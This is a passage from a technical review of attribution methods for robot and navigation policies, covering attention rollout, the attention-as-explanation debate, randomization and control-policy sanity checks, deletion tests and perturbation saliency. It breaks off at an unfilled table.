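- **Causal models distort the scores.** Abnar and Zuidema warn of a bias towards early tokens, since later positions can all read them. In practice the distortion may appear elsewhere. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative model, the explanations had large artifacts at the last two image patches.
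- **The score doesn't depend on the output.** *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives an image classifier the same map whichever class has the highest score. If a policy reads a whole movement from one position, rollout can't separate the goal's effect on the arm from its effect on the grip.
- **Deep models can make all rows alike.** Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers to predict people's ages from blood chemistry and other measurements. The rows of $R$ became more similar with depth.

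When the rows are nearly identical, the goal's score for the action position is about the same as its score for any other position, so it is weak evidence about the action in particular. Biccari and colleagues measure the similarity with half the largest total difference between any two rows, which is 0 when all rows are the same. A simple check would be to compute the goal's rollout score for some image positions as well.

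### Attention to desired returns

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* used attention weights in 2024 to explain why a policy failed to match the requested return. Decision Transformer predicts each action from the token for the current state. In a model trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, that token's attention in the first layer went mostly to other state tokens, and little went to the tokens for the desired return. The paper hypothesized that information about the return was nearly lost in this layer.

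The proposed redesign takes the returns out of the main sequence and adds two modules. In one, the state and action tokens attend only to return tokens. The other uses a small network instead of attention to convert the return at each time step into numbers that scale and shift that step's state or action vector. Together, the modules cut the average gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games, compared with Decision Transformer.

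The original model could therefore be improved a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that low attention caused its weaker performance. The redesign adds new parameters and a more direct route for the return, and each module helped when used alone, including the one without attention. The measurement also covered only one layer, and later layers could also have attended to the return tokens.

Return tokens receive 100% of the new module's attention because they are the only tokens it can attend to. The network then rescales the module's output by learned factors before adding it to the state vector, so the attention share alone doesn't measure the module's effect on the action, which could be large or small.

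### Attention and the detail of instructions

Huang and colleagues used attention to study how policies respond to more and less detailed instructions. They wrote several versions of the instructions for 20 simulated household tasks, ranging from single steps, such as soaking a rag, to overall goals, such as cleaning the shoes. They classified each version as fine, medium or coarse by how many facts about the scene the agent must track at once.

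Policies did well with fine instructions, worse with medium ones, and better again with coarse ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that policies improve with coarse instructions because they rely on vision, since coarse instructions are easier to guess from the image. A separate model trained to predict the instruction from the image had a lower loss for coarse instructions (0.047) than for fine ones (0.078).

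If this is right, attention to the instruction should fall between medium and coarse instructions, and attention to the image should rise. They counted the layers in which this happened for three kinds of policy, each with 32 layers:

| How the policy produces actions | Instruction attention rises, fine to medium | Instruction attention falls, medium to coarse | Image attention rises, medium to coarse |
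|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| All at once | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| By discrete diffusion | 17 | 23 | 24 |

Only the diffusion policy clearly fits the prediction. In the token-by-token policy, attention to the instruction fell in only 4 of 32 layers and presumably rose in the rest. Huang and colleagues tested only for a fall and reported a p-value of 1. The same test for a rise would give a p-value of about 0.00001. Attention to the image could rise at the same time because the action tokens also attend to one another. They describe the token-by-token result as similar but weaker, which understates its conflict with the prediction. They attribute the lack of a consistent pattern in the all-at-once policy to its bidirectional attention, which mixes the image and the text.

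The test also treats the 32 layers as independent trials, although each layer operates on the previous layer's output. It counts only the direction of each change, not its size.

Instruction length also complicates the comparison, because the method sums attention over all the words. Medium instructions averaged 38.6 words and coarse ones 33.6. If attention per word stayed the same, the instruction's total would fall by about 13%, which could explain some of the diffusion result. Length can't explain the rise from fine to medium in the token-by-token policy, since medium instructions were slightly shorter than fine ones.

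The behavioural evidence for the explanation is stronger. Removing the instructions lowered success by 36.3 percentage points for policies trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points, to 12.8%, for those trained on coarse ones. Giving the coarse-trained policies only a statement of the goal raised success to just 15.6%. These policies still used language, however, since removing the instructions cut their success by more than half.

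### Attention to corrections

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, compared two parts of the same prompt: the task instruction and a correction added after it. They ran five VLAs on four simulated tasks and collected the failures. They then used a vision-language model to generate a correction from footage of each failed attempt, such as moving the gripper further to the right before closing it, and a second version that gave the opposite advice.

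Park and colleagues reran each failure with the correction, with the inverted correction, and with no correction but a new random seed. To see whether the arm followed the correction, they also checked whether it moved further in the recommended direction with the correction than with its inverse. This would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

They measured attention in the component that passes language to the action generator, over frames from the part of the episode where the failure occurred. They divided the attention on each part of the prompt by its number of tokens, averaged over frames, and took the ratio of correction to task instruction:

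| Model | Attention ratio | Success with new seed | Success with correction | Success with inverse | Moved as advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.91 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% | 52.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 0.70 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% | 55.4% |
| QwenGR00T | 0.72 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 52.6% |
| InstructVLA | 0.41 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 56.0% |
| LangForce | 1.03 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 48.0% |

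LangForce gave the correction slightly more attention per token than it gave the task instruction, yet its arm moved as advised no more often than chance. InstructVLA gave the correction the least attention and moved as advised most often, though still at a rate near chance. None of the five models recovered significantly more often with the correction than with its inverse. Too little attention is therefore a poor explanation of why these models fail to follow corrections.

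Across the five models, 19.7% of reruns succeeded when the added text was a neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the task instruction, compared with 10.2% when it was a correction. The wording of a correction affected what the models did, but usually not in the intended way.

The attention ratios are not fully comparable between models. For LangForce and InstructVLA, Park and colleagues computed the ratio from the special tokens that feed the action generator. For π0 and QwenGR00T, they averaged over all positions in the vision-language model, including those of the image and the prompt. QwenGR00T's language model is causal, so tokens in the task instruction can't attend to the correction that follows them, which lowers the ratio regardless of what the action generator uses.

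Dividing by the number of tokens also obscures how much attention the correction receives in total. The corrections had a median length of about 15 words, while a task such as "put carrot on plate" has four. If each word counts as one token, π0's ratio of 0.91 would mean that the whole correction received about 3.4 times as much attention as the whole task instruction.

Park and colleagues then trained all five models on instructions that described the robot's movements in each part of an episode. The arms moved as advised in 84.4% of cases, compared with 52.7% for models given the same training with the original instructions. The attention figures come from the models before this training, so they don't show whether attention to the corrections rose as the arms followed them more often. It would be useful to measure attention again after training, because if the ratios had hardly changed,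 attention would be a poor indicator of whether a policy follows its instructions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had already argued in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace opened the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied. Their experiments test different claims:

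| Experiment | Claim it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace compare attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting words | Attention agrees with other measures of importance | Weak agreement |
| Jain and Wallace replace a trained model's attention weights | Only one pattern of attention gives the prediction | Very different patterns often give almost the same prediction |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter train models with equal weights on all words | The task requires attention | Little or no loss on three of six datasets |
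| Wiegreffe and Pinter retrain with eight random seeds | Attention patterns are stable between training runs | Stable on one dataset, variable for part of another |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter give the weights to a simpler model | The weights contain information about which words matter | The simpler model improves on all four datasets tested |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter train a model to match another's predictions with different attention | A complete model can reach the same predictions with other weights | Possible, but with less extreme differences |

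Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the first result but object mainly to the second experiment, which changed the weights separately for each input and bypassed the part of the network that normally computes them. They argue that with hundreds of weights and one output number, it is unsurprising that some other combination gives the same output. They add that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

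Their experiment with a simpler model, which processes each word without its context, is the best evidence that the attention weights are not arbitrary. When this model predicted diabetes from hospital records, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.404 with equal weights and 0.699 with weights it learned itself. The score rose to 0.753 with the original model's weights, but was only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights.

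But that last kind of model also supports part of the original criticism. On film reviews, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model whose attention differed substantially from the original model's but whose F1 score was similar (0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original). They conclude that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation of how a model links its input to its prediction.

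Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether larger attention weights mark more important inputs. Abnar and Zuidema summarise the finding as showing that they don't necessarily. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) lists this work and Jain and Wallace's as evidence that attention doesn't always give insight into a prediction.

Critics showed that attention weights can disagree with other measures of importance and that different weights can produce the same prediction. Still, trained weights often contain real information about which inputs matter, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argued in reply. They used recurrent networks with one attention layer, just before the output. A robot transformer has many such layers, which mix information from different tokens, so its weights are harder to interpret.

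Engineers who want a policy to depend more on its goal could reward it for putting more attention on the goal tokens. But the model trained to have different attention also suggests that this training might raise the attention weights without changing the policy's actions.

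## Control tests for an attribution method

Before trusting a goal share, a researcher can run the same method on networks whose dependence on the goal is known, or on networks whose training they have destroyed. If those networks get about the same score as the real policy, the score doesn't show what the policy learned.

### Randomizing the weights

The test that takes the least compute requires no new training. The researcher computes attributions on a fixed set of recorded inputs, then replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the attributions. They repeat this one layer further down at a time until the whole network is random. The attributions should change a lot. If they hardly change, they do not reflect what the policy learned in training.

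*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to image classifiers. A saliency map shows the attribution score of each pixel in an image. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same throughout. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

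Rosynski and colleagues nevertheless found two wiring errors with guided backpropagation. The findings are compatible because, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, a map can be insensitive to the weights and still reflect the architecture, and a wiring error is a fault in the architecture. But such a map can't show whether a policy has learned to use its goal.

For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The method multiplies gradients by each input's distance from the baseline, so inputs far from the baseline tend to get large scores whatever the weights are.

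A goal share that uses absolute values can be high even in a random network. Suppose 100 goal numbers each lie 4 units from the baseline and 100 image numbers each lie 1 unit from it. If all the network's gradients have the same typical size, the goal's share would be about $4/(4+1) = 80\%$.

A random network also responds to its goal input, so its goal share may not be zero, and a trained policy could have the same share by coincidence. Comparing their scores token by token as well is therefore safer.

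To compare the shares themselves, the researcher needs several random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that 20 random draws are enough for a basic significance test. If the trained policy's share is higher than all 20, the one-sided p-value is $1/21$, or just under 0.05. The paper also suggests randomizing single blocks or using partly trained versions of the network. For a VLA, the researcher could test the vision-language model from before any robot training, which would show how much of the share comes from that training.

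Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the randomization test on agents that play video games. They compared five methods that alter parts of the screen and record how the agent's output changes, including the one that Puri and colleagues tested on chess puzzles. They used 1,000 states from each of four games. Most of the methods depended clearly on the trained weights, but two gave suspicious results:

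- **Noise Sensitivity** blurs part of the screen and adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. Its maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Covering parts of the screen in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps much more dependent on the weights.
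- **LIME** divides the screen into regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score. Its maps stayed very similar by one measure, which compares edges, but not by the other two. Huber and colleagues think this is because the boundaries between regions are the same for every network.

Noise Sensitivity had a real fault, which came from the choice of output to explain, while LIME's apparent failure probably came from the similarity measure. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) likewise argues that a method can fail this test for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights. A failure therefore needs an explanation before anyone discards the method. Even if a method passes, its scores could still misstate how much the policy uses its goal, because the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights.

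### A policy with no reason to use its goal

A more direct test is to train a copy of the policy with goals that carry no information about the correct action. Engineers keep the architecture, starting weights, recordings and length of training the same, and change only the goals. They can either shuffle the goals, so that each example gets one drawn at random from the dataset, or replace them all with the same blank placeholder. Both methods produce a blank-goal policy, whose true dependence on the goal should be close to zero. Lian and colleagues trained such a policy by masking the instructions, though they measured its success and not its attributions.

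A policy trained with shuffled goals is usually a better control than one trained with only a placeholder goal. The placeholder policy hasn't learned to ignore real goals, so it may react to them arbitrarily. Testing it on the placeholder doesn't help either, because if the placeholder is also the baseline, integrated gradients gives the goal a score of zero whatever the policy has learned.

The training program should draw a new random goal each time an example comes up, because if an example always has the same wrong goal, the network can use that goal to recognise it. Networks readily memorize such fixed pairings. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of training images once and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

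To confirm that the control policy ignores its goal, the researcher can swap its goals and check that its actions barely change. The share of attribution that the method still assigns to the goal is the method's floor. This is rarely zero, because attention weights must sum to one, so the goal usually receives some, and because noise adds up instead of cancelling when absolute values are taken. A method fails the test if its floor is close to the goal share it gives for the real policy, for example 19% against 20%.

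### A policy that needs only its goal

The opposite control is a policy whose goal alone determines the action. Each training example might pair the instruction "move left" or "move right" with a randomly chosen image, so that the image gives no information about the correct movement. The method should give this goal-only policy a much higher goal share than the blank-goal policy. If it doesn't, it can't detect dependence on the goal even when the action depends on nothing else.

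Instructions that state the direction of movement are not enough by themselves. *LA4VLA* (2026) tested a policy on two such instructions, and at first its movements seemed to follow them. When the experimenters removed the image or substituted an unrelated image of the same scene, the movements for the two instructions were no longer clearly different, because the policy had been relying on the image. Training with random images prevents this. To check, the researcher can swap the image and then the goal. Only swapping the goal should change the action.

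*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a similar control for image classifiers. Each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed on ordinary photographs, so its success here suggests that the outcome of a randomization test depends partly on the task. For a goal share, it is therefore best to build the control policies from the same kinds of scene and goal as the real policy.

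### Seeds, states and paraphrases

A goal share measured on a single policy may depend heavily on chance. Two policies trained on the same data from different random seeds can distribute their attributions differently, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found with attention. Measuring one policy on thousands of states doesn't reveal this variation. If three training runs gave shares of 12%, 20% and 31%, the spread between runs would matter far more than a small error bar on any one of them. For a released model, a researcher can usually repeat only the final stage of training, which underestimates the spread.

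Researchers should report variation between states separately. From 80 runs, Li, Liu and colleagues found that π0.5's transmission ratio at step 20 was near zero, with a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.04. That interval is narrow, but it applies only to that step and model. π0's ratio at the same step was 0.41. Because neighbouring steps of an episode are so similar, researchers who estimate an interval by resampling should resample whole episodes.

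Paraphrasing a goal tests whether its share of the attribution depends on its meaning or its wording. Makowski and colleagues used three versions of each command when they measured how navigation agents depend on past images. If "put the bowl on the stove" and "place the bowl on the hob" produce the same movement but goal shares of 10% and 30%, neither figure should be reported alone. The length of each paraphrase should also be reported, because extra words can raise the goal's total attribution.

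### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

If a method has found the inputs that matter, deleting them should change the action more than deleting others. The researcher deletes the highest-scored tokens, runs the policy again and records how much the action changes, then does the same with randomly chosen tokens. The method fails the test if deleting its highest-scored tokens changes the action no more than deleting random ones.

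The random deletions have to come from the same channels as the highest-scored tokens. Suppose the ten highest-scored tokens are all in a 20-token instruction, and the image has 500 tokens. Ten tokens drawn at random from all 520 would include, on average, only 0.4 from the instruction. The comparison would then show that deleting half of the instruction matters more than deleting about ten image tokens, which is little evidence that the method chose the right words.

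Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in training, so the action may change because the input is unfamiliar and not because it lacks information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be for an image classifier in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

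They therefore proposed retraining after deletion. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scored pixels from all the training and test images, trained five new networks, and measured how far accuracy fell. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, lowered accuracy far more than random removal did.

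Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining also has a weakness, since it tests a different network from the one that produced the attributions. The new network can learn to use information that the original ignored. If two inputs carry the same information, deleting the one that the original relied on may not lower accuracy. This is a serious problem for measuring dependence on goals, because a policy retrained without instructions can do nearly as well whenever the scene reveals the task.

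The shape of the deleted area affects the result too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs without using any attributions. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted a single rectangle. Blurring an attribution map makes the selected areas more compact, and this improved the map's score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. A later version of the benchmark, meant to reduce these distortions, had the same problem.

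There is also no neutral way to replace deleted input. Huber and colleagues ran the deletion test in reverse, starting from a fully obscured screen and uncovering the highest-scored pixels first. Methods that score pixels by covering parts of the screen in black did well when the test also used black. When the test used random noise, in two of the four games no method in the main comparison beat random maps at finding the pixels behind the choice of action. It is therefore worth running a deletion test with at least two kinds of replacement and reporting the results for each.

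### An early test on agents that follow instructions

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapted deletion to agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. These agents remember earlier steps, so a word deleted halfway through an episode may still influence them. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted the words from the first step onward, forced the agent along its original route, and checked whether it chose a different action at the step in question. They also tried keeping only the highest-scored words. The figures below are for buildings unseen in training, where the directions averaged 30 tokens and the test deleted or kept four.

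| Method | Transformer agent: choice changes when words deleted | When only those words kept | Recurrent agent: choice changes when words deleted | When only those words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 28.7% | 47.0% | 21.3% | 49.8% |
| Attention with value vectors | 29.4% | 46.0% | 26.7% | 46.0% |
| Gradient | 36.3% | 41.0% | 25.1% | 47.7% |
| Gradient times input | 35.4% | 42.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
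| Grad-CAM | 36.0% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 35.8% |

A good method should score high on deletion and low on keeping. Integrated gradients was clearly the best for the transformer agent. For the recurrent agent, multiplying the gradient by the input did about as well as integrated gradients, and on a second dataset with longer directions it did slightly better at deletion (76.2% versus 72.0%). Attention weights did worst in most comparisons.

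Deleting the words that people had marked as relevant to each step changed the transformer agent's choice 36.7% of the time, while deleting the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed it 49.1% of the time. An attribution that looks sensible to a person may therefore be less faithful than one that doesn't.

The comparison has no random deletions, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the attention weights were. The test may also favour integrated gradients, because the method's baseline was an instruction made of padding tokens and half of the deletions replaced words with a similar placeholder. The test only ranks words within an instruction, so a method could do well and still misjudge the instruction's influence relative to the image's.

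Results for these older agents may not carry over to current ones. Makowski and colleagues tested four newer agents built on vision-language models, and compared integrated gradients with a method that alters the input and measures the change in the route. They measured how often the top 1% of pixels fell in areas that people had marked as important, which was 42–52% for integrated gradients and 48–66% for the other method. These figures show agreement with people, not faithfulness.

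### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Comparing results with a second attribution method is a poor substitute for a control test, because methods can disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had found that methods disagreed about the same prediction. The paper also compares six methods on tables, text and images. Four are based on gradients, and the other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs.

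On tabular data about defendants and loan applicants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient times input, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

The pairs of methods that agreed use similar calculations. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input whenever the network is linear along the path. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either method in a pair is right.

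Related methods can also mislead in the same way. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad with a little noise both gave the goal of the saturated $\tanh$ policy a tiny share. Engineers can also train a network so that attribution methods agree on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement one of the training objectives.

Disagreement between two attribution methods doesn't prove that one is wrong, since they can correctly measure different things. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways and each has passed the control tests.

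### Calibrating a share of 20%

The control policies make a raw share interpretable. The numbers in this table are invented. Each is an average over five training seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| Method | Blank-goal policy | Trained policy | Goal-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 18% ± 3 | 20% ± 3 | 26% ± 3 |
| Gradients, absolute values | 4% ± 1 | 20% ± 3 | 84% ± 4 |
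| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 2% ± 1 | 20% ± 3 | 38% ± 4 |

The trained policy has a goal share of 20% by every method. To place it between the two controls, subtract the blank-goal share and divide by the distance between them:

$$c = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{blank-goal}}{\text{goal-only} - \text{blank-goal}}$$

For attention weights, $c = 2/8 = 25\%$, but the gap of 2 points is smaller than the spread between seeds, so the result is no evidence that the policy uses its goal. For gradients, $c = 16/80 = 20\%$. The policy is clearly more sensitive to its goal than the blank-goal policy is, but far less than the goal-only policy. For integrated gradients, $c = 18/36 = 50\%$, which puts the policy halfway between the controls.

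Each method defines its scale differently, so the same policy can score 20% with one method and 50% with another. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the goal determines half of the action.

A good policy shouldn't necessarily score 100%. The goal-only policy can ignore the image, but a robot told to put the bowl on the stove has to find both in the image. If behavioural tests have already shown that a policy follows its goals in similar scenes, its share is a better target than the goal-only policy's.

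## Gradient attributions compared with interventions

An attribution method can pass its control tests and still give inaccurate scores for a particular policy. Comparing the scores with the results of interventions is a more direct check. Researchers have done this for game-playing agents, agents that follow directions through buildings, and most recently individual layers of robot policies.

### Perturbation saliency

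Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret, so they replaced the gradient with a small intervention. They blur one patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's logits change. For a frame $I$ and a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

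Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M_{ij}$ is a mask that fades with distance from the centre of the patch, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Writing $z$ for the vector of logits, the patch's score is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2$$

Huber and colleagues tested this score under the name Noise Sensitivity. Greydanus and colleagues compute it at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 extra runs of the network. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square would also add new edges and colours.

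This intervention is closely related to a gradient. If the blur is slight and $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels, then

$$S_{ij} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert J\,(I' - I) \rVert^2$$

The score therefore approximates the derivative in the direction of blurring the patch. Greydanus and colleagues think this makes their maps clearer, since a plain gradient also responds to changes that no realistic image would contain. But a slight perturbation, like a gradient, can miss the effect of a saturated input.

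In an early version of the work, Greydanus and colleagues ran a test much like the blank-goal control. They added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each frame. For some agents the hints encoded the move an expert agent would make, and for others they were random. After three million frames of training, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the experimenters could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. This is good evidence that perturbation maps can detect heavy reliance on one part of the input. It is weaker evidence that they can detect partial reliance, because the two kinds of agent were extreme cases and the experimenters compared the maps by eye.

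### Editing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims based on such maps from 11 of them. Every claim treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims were accompanied by further experiments, and only two of those involved changing the game to see how the agent responded.

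Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. Editing the game's state this way produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring a frame gives the network a picture that the game could never produce.

The best-known explanation was that agents playing Breakout learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. Greydanus and colleagues had seen saliency appear on one part of the wall and stay there for 70 frames, and called this a "tunneling mode". If the agent recognises tunnels in general, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it weakened when they moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't mirror the saliency map either.

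This counts against the claim that the agent learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are. The map could still be faithful, because an agent that values a tunnel only in a familiar place would produce maps like these. To distinguish such an agent from an unfaithful map, one would also have to check whether the agent's play changed when the tunnel moved.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the edit, so its actions depended on the displayed score. But the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way under every edit. They correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency for each of three kinds of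 saliency map, and no correlation exceeded 0.29.

The maps therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but they did little to show which edits would do harm. A goal share could fail in the same way. It might stay at 20% while one new instruction redirects the robot correctly and another makes it drop the bowl.

In the third test, enemies near the player in Amidar seemed more salient than distant ones. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and saliency for each of five enemies, first in ordinary play and then while moving the enemies. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are more salient.

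| Kind of map | How it scores an enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when enemies are moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Paints over the whole object | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation | Blurs a patch | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Jacobian | Takes the gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for all five |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that an enemy's distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency. In ordinary play, the perturbation maps showed a modest negative correlation between the two for every enemy, but it mostly disappeared when the experimenters controlled the distance. Something that usually accompanies a nearby enemy may have caused the correlation. The exact zeros for the Jacobian maps are odd, and may mean that the gradient at those pixels didn't respond to the moved enemies at all.

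Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. For example, replacing the goal "put the bowl on the stove" with "open the drawer" is a poor test of dependence on "stove", because it also changes the object and the kind of movement. Adding noise to the word vectors has the opposite fault, since it may not change the request in any way a person could describe.

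### The interventional significance score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, adapted perturbation to VLAs with their interventional significance score. Their method blurs a random selection of image regions at once, runs the policy, records how far the action moves, and repeats this with many random selections. Let $m_i^{(k)}$ be 0 if the $k$-th mask hides region $i$ and 1 if it leaves the region visible, and let $p$ be the probability that a region stays visible. The score from $N$ masks is

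$$\mathrm{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1 - m_i^{(k)}\big)\, \lVert a^{(k)} - a \rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the original action and $a^{(k)}$ is the action under the $k$-th mask. This estimates the average squared change in the action when region $i$ is hidden, whatever else is hidden with it.

The squared change is a proxy for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is exactly $\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\mu'$ is the mean with the mask applied. Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5, which generates actions by flow matching, so the equality is only approximate for that model. They acknowledge that the score can be misleading when several different actions would be reasonable.

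The score is suitable for ranking regions but not for calculating shares. Suppose the action depends on region A but not region B, hiding A changes the action by a squared distance of 1, and each region stays visible half the time. Masks that hide A always change the action, so A scores 1. Half the masks that hide B also hide A, so B scores 0.5 and gets a third of the total. Subtracting the average change over masks that leave a region visible corrects the scores to 1 for A and 0 for B, so a goal share should be calculated from the corrected scores.

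Zhang and colleagues used the ranking to calculate the fraction of the highest-scored pixels that lay in areas irrelevant to the task, such as the background. Across 41 simulated tasks, each run with five random seeds, this fraction correlated with the success rate at −0.77. The policy succeeded 59% of the time on the 18 tasks it had trained on and 24% of the time on the others. Unfamiliar tasks could both lower success and scatter the policy's sensitivity, so the correlation doesn't show that reliance on the background caused the failures. They chose the top 10% of pixels as their standard measure because it gave the strongest correlation of the five cut-offs they tried.

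Their second piece of evidence compares the interventional score with attention weights. They altered the texture, shape or patches of irrelevant areas, then correlated the change in each map with the change in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the interventional score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. The test favours their method because its maps are built from changes in the action. They didn't test a gradient method. With 100 masks, one map took 5.2 seconds, about 66 times as long as computing an action.

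The score's definition also covers instruction tokens, which are replaced with an average text vector. But the experiments hid only parts of the image, so they provide no evidence about how well the score measures dependence on the goal.

### Four navigation agents

Makowski and colleagues compared this score with integrated gradients on four navigation agents: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA. Because these agents choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping, the interventional score was the change in the predicted route, combining position and heading. People marked the parts of the image that mattered for the next move at 200 recorded decision points. The table shows the proportion of the highest-scored pixels that fell inside the marked areas.

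| Agent | Top 1%, interventional | Top 1%, integrated gradients | Top 50%, interventional | Top 50%, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The peaks of the interventional maps agreed better with people, and the difference was clear for three of the four agents. Over the top half of the pixels, integrated gradients did slightly better for three of the four. Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients weaken over the long path back through the network, which would make their maps diffuse.

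A map can agree with people and still be wrong about what the agent used. If an agent turned left whenever it saw a certain wallpaper, but people marked the doorway, a faithful map would score zero and a map that highlighted the doorway would score perfectly. The study doesn't report what a random map would score. For CorrectNav, the top-half figures imply that people marked between about 18% and 37% of the average image, assuming that the lower half contained no more marked pixels than the top half. Both methods scored above that range at their peaks.

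The two methods also explained different outputs. Integrated gradients explained the log-probability of the generated tokens, and the interventional score explained the resulting route. Part of the gap between the methods could come from this difference in outputs rather than from the difference between gradients and interventions.

Makowski and colleagues applied only the interventional score to the instruction. At about 100 decision points, they deleted groups of one, three or five words and checked whether the route changed. In a separate closed-loop test, they blurred the oldest images in the agent's memory and measured success.

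| Agent | Cases where no deletion changed the route | Highest-scored word was in the phrase people marked | Success with clear memory | Success with 90% of memory blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
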